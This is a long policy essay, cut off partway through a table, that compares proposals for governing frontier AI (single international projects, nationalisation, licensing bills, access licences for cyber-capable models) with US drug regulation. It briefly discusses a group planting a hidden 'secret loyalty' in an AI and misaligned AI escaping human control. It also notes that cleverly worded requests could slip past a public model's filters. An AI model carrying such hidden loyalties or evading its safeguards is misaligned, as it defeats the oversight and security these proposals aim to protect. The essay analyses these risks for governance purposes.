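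A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), explains that MAGIC could be patient because a global cap on compute would hold back everyone else, leaving it with nobody to race. The paper also gives MAGIC the job of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

MAGIC would be among the most secure facilities on Earth. It would keep its sensitive computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups, investigate their backgrounds and monitor how they lived. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and scientists who left could not work on similar projects elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy is possible. That American programme built the first atomic bombs and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But it hid the bomb better from the public than from the Soviet Union, the most important rival. Belfield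 notes that the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the project, was passing its secrets to the Soviets.

Member countries would share what MAGIC produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific discoveries, perhaps including new medicines, made with AI systems built for particular research problems. Copying a discovery costs almost nothing, so MAGIC could give it to every member. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the profits. These benefits are meant to persuade countries with no hope of winning an AI race to join the moratorium. Members might not see the research itself, because each additional country with access would make a leak more likely.

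The paper leaves out much of what a government would need to know before signing. It does not consider whether the moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would enforce it, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and build a treaty on them. It also gives no voting rules for MAGIC and no procedure for removing its leaders. These omissions are more serious for a monopoly than for one laboratory among several, because nobody else could legally take over the work if MAGIC were badly run.

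### An allied partnership with first claim on chips

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes a way to come close to having a single developer without banning the others. The United States and its allies would form a partnership with private companies to train the largest models. The companies that make the best AI chips would sell them to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else.

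The plan starts from the rising cost of developing advanced AI. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, and Belfield thought another jump of that size was possible by 2030. That jump would require a data centre using five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which few companies could afford. Belfield bases the plan on the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, in which American allies share the costs and get levels of access that depend on their contributions. He acknowledges that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

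The partnership would grow in stages. It would first order the next generation of chips, since other buyers would already have claimed the current one, and then train a model as a pilot project. If the pilot went well, the partnership would buy each new generation of chips and build larger computing clusters. Private developers could eventually join. Those that stayed out could train smaller models, adapt the partnership's models or buy its older chips.

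In the drug system, this would be like letting any company make cocaine but giving Stepan first claim on every shipment of coca leaf. The number of suppliers would fall because the others could not get enough leaf. Belfield says AI development could go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one." This concentration would last only as long as the newest chips gave a decisive advantage. He accepts that the case for the partnership would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

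The United States would make the final decisions, but allies and companies would receive notice, could give their views, and could withdraw. Belfield compares the partnership with private companies and with a purely American project on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

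### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's design lies between the other two. Like MAGIC, it would ban large training runs outside the project, but the United States would lead the project. He named it after Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in the 1960s.

Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and would have to show that the models could not do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models if they respected the limit, and would lose all AI-related trade if they did not.

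The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent. The project would reserve 10 percent for all countries that followed the rules and sell the remaining 23 percent to other members, including companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes. Most matters would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

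The second condition, that five other founders agree, could become the only restraint on the United States in these votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares lost their votes, the American shares would make up at least 67.5 percent of the remaining voting shares, enough to reach two-thirds without any other country. The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note mentions the two-thirds vote but leaves out the founders' consent.

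The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the technical work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. MAGIC would slow AI progress from the start, but MacAskill accepts that his project would speed it up at first. He would "gladly trade" an earlier arrival of AGI for more control over its development, because a project far ahead of its competitors would be able to stop when it needed to. The earlier arrival is a reason for concern if the world needs more time to prepare for AGI.

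MacAskill is only tentatively in favour. He worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power, and expects many of his details to be wrong. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes his note, says most of the work belongs to a line of research that the organisation does not plan to pursue further.

An international project need not be exclusive. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) want countries other than the United States and China to pool their chips, researchers and data and build a frontier model together. They worry that these countries will otherwise depend on foreign models or fall behind. Their project would compete with existing frontier developers, whereas MAGIC would try to end that competition.

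### Nationalisation

In 2026, several people called for public ownership of AI companies. Who owns AI developers is a separate question from how many there should be, and most of these proposals would leave several.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The government would get votes and board seats at each company, which it could use to block harmful decisions, and the public would share the profits. Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to Trump administration officials well before Sanders announced his plan.

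Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further than half. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says oligarchs should not control it. The weapon comparison is closer to the argument for MAGIC, since governments do not usually let several companies compete to sell such weapons.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take over the two companies after a financial crash. It would turn their research into public laboratories and run their computing like a water or electricity utility. Other private laboratories could continue. Schneier and Sanders also suggest that the public laboratories limit the resources they spend on training according to the costs and benefits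 to the public. This limit is closer to DEA's production quota than anything in the three plans for a single project, although they do not explain how to calculate it.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as shareholdings. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and that competition does this better. Belfield objects to outright ownership on more practical grounds. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke fierce political and legal opposition. He therefore prefers a partnership from which companies can profit.

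### How the designs compare with coca

| Question | Coca | MAGIC | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the supplier? | DEA, through registration | Countries that sign the treaty | The US government, with allies and companies | The founders create the project; a two-thirds vote chooses its contractors |
| Who caps its output? | DEA, through quotas and import permits | MAGIC itself, which stops if it cannot prove a design safe | Governments and investors, when they decide whether to fund the next stage | Member countries, when they vote on releasing models |
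| Who inspects it? | DEA | A monitoring agency, which the plan barely describes | Congress and the courts, perhaps with an international agency | The plan names no outside inspector |
| Can anyone replace it? | Yes, DEA can register another company | Not legally | Rivals are legal but lack the newest chips | Members can replace the contractor, but not easily the project |

None of the three AI plans has an equivalent of DEA, an agency that makes no cocaine but has power over every company that does. In two of them, the supplier would do part of the regulator's job. *Taking control* would have MAGIC help stop illegal competitors, and MacAskill's project would decide whether anyone else could train a large model. This seems unwise, because if the established opium importers had made DEA's decisions, they would probably have kept their rivals out.

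### The danger of concentrated power

A monopoly on cocaine can do limited harm. Mallinckrodt could charge high prices, but owning cocaine did not help it stop DEA from letting Roxane into the market. The owner of the only AGI might use it to run a lobbying campaign, find gaps in the rules or break into its regulator's computers, and the regulator would have no comparable AI to help it respond.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's main concern is that a single project would remove the outsiders best able to hold it to account. Rival developers understand the technology and have a commercial reason to expose one another's misconduct. Competition also pushes them to sell their best models, which gives other people and institutions access to powerful AI. A sole developer could keep its best model for itself. It would probably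 also work more closely with the government, because the president's limited attention would not be split among several developers, and this would leave the country with fewer independent centres of power.

In the worst case, they warn, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. The group could, for example, give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. If government offices and the armed forces later relied on that AI, the group could use it against them. With several developers, more people outside the project would have the skill to discover the secret loyalty, and the group would face opponents with AI of similar strength.

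Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. They doubt it would reduce racing much. China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights, and American leaders who had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. They also think the government could regulate the race between Western companies and help several of them protect their weights.

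Their conclusion depends partly on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10 percent, and say many people put it higher. Someone who thought the chance was 50 percent could agree with everything they say about dictatorship and still want a single developer, provided that developer would actually go more slowly.

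Some people argue that the market will produce a monopoly anyway, so governments may as well design a good one. Abecassis and colleagues see signs of a tendency toward monopoly, because training a frontier model is very expensive and serving each extra customer is cheap. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high training costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue equally and both make a profit.

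### The safeguards that supporters offer

Belfield relies mostly on oversight. Congress and the courts would supervise the partnership, and the law would protect employees who reported wrongdoing. The United States also could not easily hide a training run from the allies that were helping to pay for it, and those allies could leave if the United States abused its position.

The allies' threat to leave would be strongest at the beginning, when the project still needed their money and chipmaking equipment. Once the project had built AGI in the United States, they would have much less to bargain with. By Belfield's own account, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

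MacAskill proposes two technical measures to stop the United States from taking over the project after it has built AGI. All the founders would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are better than a promise, but half of the data centres would be in the United States, where the government might be able to disable the switches before using the computers. MacAskill also proposes dividing the weights only if it is "technically feasible."

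Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project's role. It could train models and test their safety, then share versions almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Mallinckrodt had a similar arrangement with the firms that packaged its cocaine. The law could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies. But Hadshar and Davidson do not think any plan they have seen is nearly strong enough. Without competitors, the project would not have to sell good models to survive. It would share them only because a rule required it to, and it might be powerful enough to get the rule changed.

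## The case for a few licensed developers

Many people who want strict control over frontier AI would let any company train the most capable models, rather than create a monopoly, once it met demanding standards for security, testing and outside inspection. Few companies would qualify, because compliance and computing power would be expensive, but a newcomer that met the standards would have a right to join them.

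The DEA interprets the coca and opium law in much the same way, so it let Johnson Matthey enter the opium trade over the objections of the existing importers.

### Setting standards or fixing the number

A regulator can set standards and let the market determine the number of developers. If it fixes the number instead, it has to pick the developers and defend its choice to everyone it refused. Under the standards approach, rivals stay in business and can expose one another's misconduct, which Hadshar and Davidson feared a single project would prevent. Customers can also switch to another developer if the regulator shuts one down.

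The obvious weakness of licensing several developers is that they can still race each other. Supporters answer that a rule binding all of them removes much of the disadvantage of being cautious. If every developer must wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, none falls behind the others by waiting. But this holds only among companies the law reaches, and those companies can still race on anything the rule doesn't cover.

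Standards also don't limit total output, which the DEA controls separately through quotas. If five qualified AI developers each doubled the size of their training runs, a regulator that only checked standards would have no reason to object.

MAGIC and MacAskill's project would fix the number of developers at one for the largest models. None of the licensing proposals below fixes the number of developers or a total quantity. The closest proposal to a ceiling comes from OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November they called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. These limits would cap what a model can do, but not how many models there are or how much people use them.

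A standard can work as a hidden cap. A regulator could require security so expensive that only two companies could afford it, without having to announce or justify a limit of two.

### From licensing to testing, 2023 to 2025

The idea attracted wide support in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of released models, and models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, a register of developers and a way to enforce compliance, possibly by licensing "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI." They also warned that regulators could stifle innovation or move too slowly.

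At a Senate hearing that May, Altman called for an agency that would license the most capable models and could take licences away. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for government approval of AI models, lists him among the idea's public supporters, along with Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included licences for advanced models.

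In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) showed how separate licences could cover the data centre, the training and the release. Microsoft would need a licence to run the computers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model on them and another to offer it to customers. He thought licensing only the release would be a mistake, because another country could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre before the regulator saw it.

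By 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley had turned to compulsory testing. Their bill that year would make developers above a compute threshold submit models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

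### Approval, step by step

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has seen experimental evidence that it is safe and has said yes. *Certified Safe* adapts the process that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new types of aircraft:

1. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable and predicts how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator verifies the safety and security measures.
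2. Training goes ahead under monitoring. Meanwhile the regulator lists the requirements that the finished model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions for legal use.
5. The developer keeps up the required safety and security measures for as long as the model is in use.

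The training authorisation licenses training, while the deployment card approves a particular product. The plan needs both because, with the card alone, a developer could train a dangerous model and use it privately without applying to release it.

*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the 346 people killed when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the plane after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees. AI regulators would be under similar pressure to rely on company employees, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

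An aircraft regulator also knows roughly what to test. Engineers understand why wings break, and the FAA can require a wing to bear a certain load. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for showing that an AI model is safe. *Certified Safe* says the plan's main unsolved problems include writing that list and designing reliable experiments for it. Until someone solves them, a regulator would have to approve models on evidence it could not fully trust, or refuse them without being able to say what developers would need to show.

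### The FDA and DEA do different jobs

People who favour approval often call for "an FDA for AI." The FDA got its power over new drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The S. E. Massengill Company had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of the medicine, a liquid for strep throat, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress also required clinical trials of safety and effectiveness.

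The FDA decides whether a product is fit to sell. It does not refuse a safe painkiller because another company already makes enough, or limit how many tablets a company may sell. The DEA decides who may make a controlled drug and how much they may make. A company with a new opioid tablet has to satisfy both agencies.

An FDA for AI would therefore not limit the number of developers or their combined output. It would suit dangers that lie in a particular model, such as an ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but it would do less about dangers that grow with the number of models. Suppose the regulator found 100 models acceptable, and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a given year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent.

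In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found four places where the comparison fits badly.

Frontier AI is hard to define as a product because developers and customers keep retraining models and connecting them to new tools, whereas a pill has the same ingredients in every bottle. The harms are also deeply uncertain. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a frontier model, let alone give each item a probability, in the way that a drug trial can count heart attacks. Harm from AI can spread to people who never used it. Several companies may share the work of building, adapting and running one system, so it is unclear which of them should apply for a license.

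Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They think better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these problems.

Their point about harm spreading actually supports the DEA side of the drug system. Most medicines mainly endanger the patient who takes them, but a diverted opioid can kill someone who never had a prescription. Congress gave the DEA control over makers, quantities and records for that reason. Stolen model weights are more like a diverted opioid than a medicine with side effects.

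### Proposals before Congress in late 2026

Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan developed the most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that draft with state laws. The House received the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

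The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below. The spending and revenue figures cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
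| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed auditor to assess its safeguards continuously |

Unlike a firm seeking a DEA registration, a developer registering under the FRONTIER Act would only join a public list and would not need anyone's approval to train a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls the list the first federal registry of frontier developers and notes that developers would also have to disclose their owners.

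The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does require licences for auditors. An auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The government's strongest power would be the emergency order. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the Secretary could renew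 a final order after a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer would need government approval before starting. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer continue unless the government stopped it, so the government would have to discover the danger in time.

The revenue test would also miss a company that spent $10 billion of its investors' money on training and sold nothing, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. The company would stay out of the upper two tiers and so avoid the framework, the audit and the registry. It could be among the most important to watch, because it would have no customers to notice problems.

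In September 2026 senators were considering a broader law that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

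*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared in November without a named author, borrows from the control of nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Federal agencies would spend six months defining hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models, and check the safeguards during development. Defence contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the harm. The framework contains no cap and no licence, which is odd given its nuclear comparison, because US nuclear power plants need a licence to operate.

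Amodei went further on 30 November. According to VandeHei and Allen, he suggested compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and a 60-to-90-day pause before a developer may use a new model to build the next. He also suggested giving the government authority to block training or release. If officials reviewed every large training run in advance, that authority would amount to a training licence.

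| Proposal | Permission needed before training? | Who could stop a model? | Limit on the number of developers or total output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Yes, above a compute threshold | The regulator, by refusing approval | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | No |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | No | It gives nobody this power explicitly | No |
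| Amodei, November 2026 | Not necessarily | The government | No |

Congress had passed none of this by early December. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, so for now they largely police themselves. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The FRONTIER Act would be quick by Washington's standards, but after it passed, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

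### Would the rules protect the companies that asked for them?

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, used the term for Amodei's plan because he thinks big companies could afford to comply with the rules and start-ups could not. He wrote that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially labs that sell one family of models. He said the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses are adopting.

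The objection is worth taking seriously, partly because of who is asking for regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write Anderljung and colleagues' paper, though not on behalf of their employers. Even if all these people are sincere, their companies could benefit from rules that keep others out.

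Amodei replies that voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, which would justify rules for anyone able to build it. Anthropic has made some sacrifices without waiting for a law, including delaying the training of its next model by six weeks. That is some evidence of sincerity, though a delay is easier for a company in the lead than for one trying to catch up.

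Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply instead that small companies would be exempt. Representative Scott Franklin said it covers "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models," according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. A rough calculation mostly supports him. If an audit cost $10 million a year, three years of audits would add 3 percent to the costs of a developer that had spent $1 billion, the minimum for the "large" tier. That would be a nuisance, but it would not keep out a company that could raise $1 billion.

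Sacks's worry about customised models has more substance, at least on one reading of the bill. The bill counts both a model's original training and any later modification towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A small company that adapted a very large open-weight model might therefore become a "frontier developer". It would not need an audit, but it would have to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents. Congress could remove the doubt by counting only the computing that each company does itself.

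Exempting small developers also carries a risk. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customise. The more a law exempts small companies to avoid regulatory capture, the more it depends on dangerous models coming only from large companies.

Established opium importers used DEA's hearings to fight newcomers, and AI licensees might do the same. An AI law could avoid this by letting existing licensees submit evidence about an applicant's safety without giving them a right to a hearing or to argue that the market has enough suppliers.

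Capture can also happen while standards are being written. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Legislators may have copied those practices because they work, or because companies did not fight rules they already followed. Either way, the laws add little for companies that already followed those practices. The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own new rules on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits, a limit the largest developers have good reason to want.

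The auditors are another weak point, because under the FRONTIER Act a very large developer would choose its own. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage securities got top grades. Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation but likes the idea of independent evaluators with real access to the companies. The threat of losing a licence would give auditors a reason to be strict, and Congress would get a yearly report on their independence. Still, DEA does not let Stepan choose its inspector, and Commerce could likewise assign the auditors.

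### Constitutional limits

An American training licence would probably face challenges under the First Amendment, the separation of powers and the Fifth Amendment. Congress has not created one, so no court has ruled on one, but older cases give some idea of how courts might rule.

The free-speech argument is that a model consists of code and data, so requiring official permission to create or publish it is a prior restraint, which courts distrust more than punishment after the fact. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing encryption source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

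Weights are harder to describe as speech, since nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading them. Training is also an industrial activity that uses a lot of electricity and machinery. Requiring a licence to train would therefore be easier to defend than banning the publication of weights, particularly if the government was concerned with what the model could do rather than what it might say.

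Anderljung and colleagues listed highly persuasive disinformation and help with biological weapons among the dangerous abilities that might justify regulation. A regulator that refused a licence over disinformation would have to judge political content, and would probably lose in court. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* avoids this problem by limiting its examiners to national security questions.

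If courts did treat a licence as a restraint on speech, the regulator would have to work quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required the board to act within a short time limit and carry the burden of proof, and it required a prompt court decision. DEA's handling of Johnson Matthey took years longer than that test would have allowed.

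The delegation argument is that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected such a challenge to the drug laws in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Two people convicted of making a newly banned stimulant had argued that Congress could not let the Attorney General ban drugs temporarily. The Court upheld the power because the law required him to find an "imminent hazard to the public safety" and limited the power in other ways. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is at least as specific, because it gives figures for deaths and damage.

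A licence that an agency created without Congress would be easier to challenge in court. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and deciding who may build frontier AI would surely qualify. Using private auditors also raises a legal problem, because Congress cannot give private companies the power to regulate others. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private body's role in running a telephone subsidy because the agency made the final decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would refer dangerous models to the Commerce Secretary, who would decide what to do.

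The FRONTIER Act's due process protections would normally give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to wait. After the order, the developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington.

Courts have long let officials act before a hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed the city to seize and destroy poultry it judged spoiled without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if the birds had been sound. Money could compensate that owner, but an AI developer that wrongly lost three months might never regain its position, so it would have a better claim to be heard before the order took effect.

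## The case for licensing access to the strongest models

An access licence would apply to the use of AI models, whereas the licences described so far apply to the companies that build them. Developers could train any model they liked, but could offer their strongest models only to approved customers for approved purposes.

The case for licensing access is clearest in cybersecurity. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software is useful both to the engineer who wants to fix it and to the criminal who wants to break in. A regulator can't use a training licence to separate the two, because it grants the licence before anyone has used the model. Refusing the licence would keep the model from the engineer as well, and that loss could be large. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 organisations with early access to one restricted model found more than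 10,000 serious security flaws in about two months.

American law treats cocaine similarly. A surgeon may use it to numb a patient's nose, but selling it in a nightclub is a crime.

### How drug law controls the last steps

The CSA controls each sale of a Schedule II drug, from the manufacturer to the patient. Wholesalers, pharmacies, hospitals and doctors need their own DEA registrations. A pharmacy buying oxycodone must use an official order form or its electronic equivalent, and both buyer and seller must keep records for at least two years.

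Patients don't register, but they need a prescription. A doctor may write one only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an improper prescription also breaks the law. Pharmacists may not refill a Schedule II prescription, so the patient has to go back to the doctor for a new one.

Manufacturers and wholesalers must also report suspicious orders to DEA, such as those that are unusually large or frequent for that customer. If a small-town pharmacy suddenly orders ten times its normal amount of oxycodone, the wholesaler is supposed to notice. This duty conflicts with the wholesaler's interest in selling more. During the opioid epidemic, the federal government accused McKesson, one of the largest wholesalers, of failing to report such orders, and the company paid to settle the claims.

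Each of these controls has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Drug control | What it does | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of doctors and pharmacies | Limits who may handle the drug | Identity checks and vetting of organisations |
| Prescription | Ties a dose to one patient and a medical purpose | Approved purposes, such as testing one's own software |
| Order forms and records | Show where the drug went | Logs of requests and answers |
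| Suspicious-order report | Warns DEA of possible diversion | Automatic flags, followed by a review of the account |
| Loss of registration | Stops further purchases | Closing the account, or returning it to ordinary access |

Anthropic and OpenAI had introduced versions of all of these by late 2026, without a law requiring them to.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

In early April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The company gave access only to the 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

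Anthropic had few places and gave them to organisations defending software that would cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. DEA registers doctors quite differently. It checks whether a doctor is qualified and trustworthy, not how many patients the doctor has, so a village doctor can get the same registration as a large hospital's head surgeon.

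A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the same class of model. Fable 5 blocks some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes the user to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, so the main difference for approved customers is that some safeguards are removed.

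Drug law makes a similar distinction with codeine. Pure codeine is in Schedule II, but cough syrup containing a small amount is in a much less strict schedule. Extracting the codeine from the syrup takes some chemistry, whereas a cleverly worded request that the filters miss might be enough to get Mythos's capabilities from Fable. The safety of the public version therefore depends on its filters.

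Security teams now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program and biologists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Since 6 October the cyber programme has had three levels of access, all closed to free-plan users, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their Mythos data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep it for now.

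In August Anthropic also began sharing the model's abilities without handing over the model. Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs inside a product called Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This is like a nurse giving a patient an injection in hospital instead of sending the patient home with the bottle. The product largely determines what the model is used for, so Anthropic has less need to trust what customers say about their purpose.

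### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February with automated identity checks, and later added higher levels for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access. Ordinary customers' requests for help with hacking techniques often meet a refusal, and approved customers get fewer refusals. OpenAI set out these levels in late November:

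| Level | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply |
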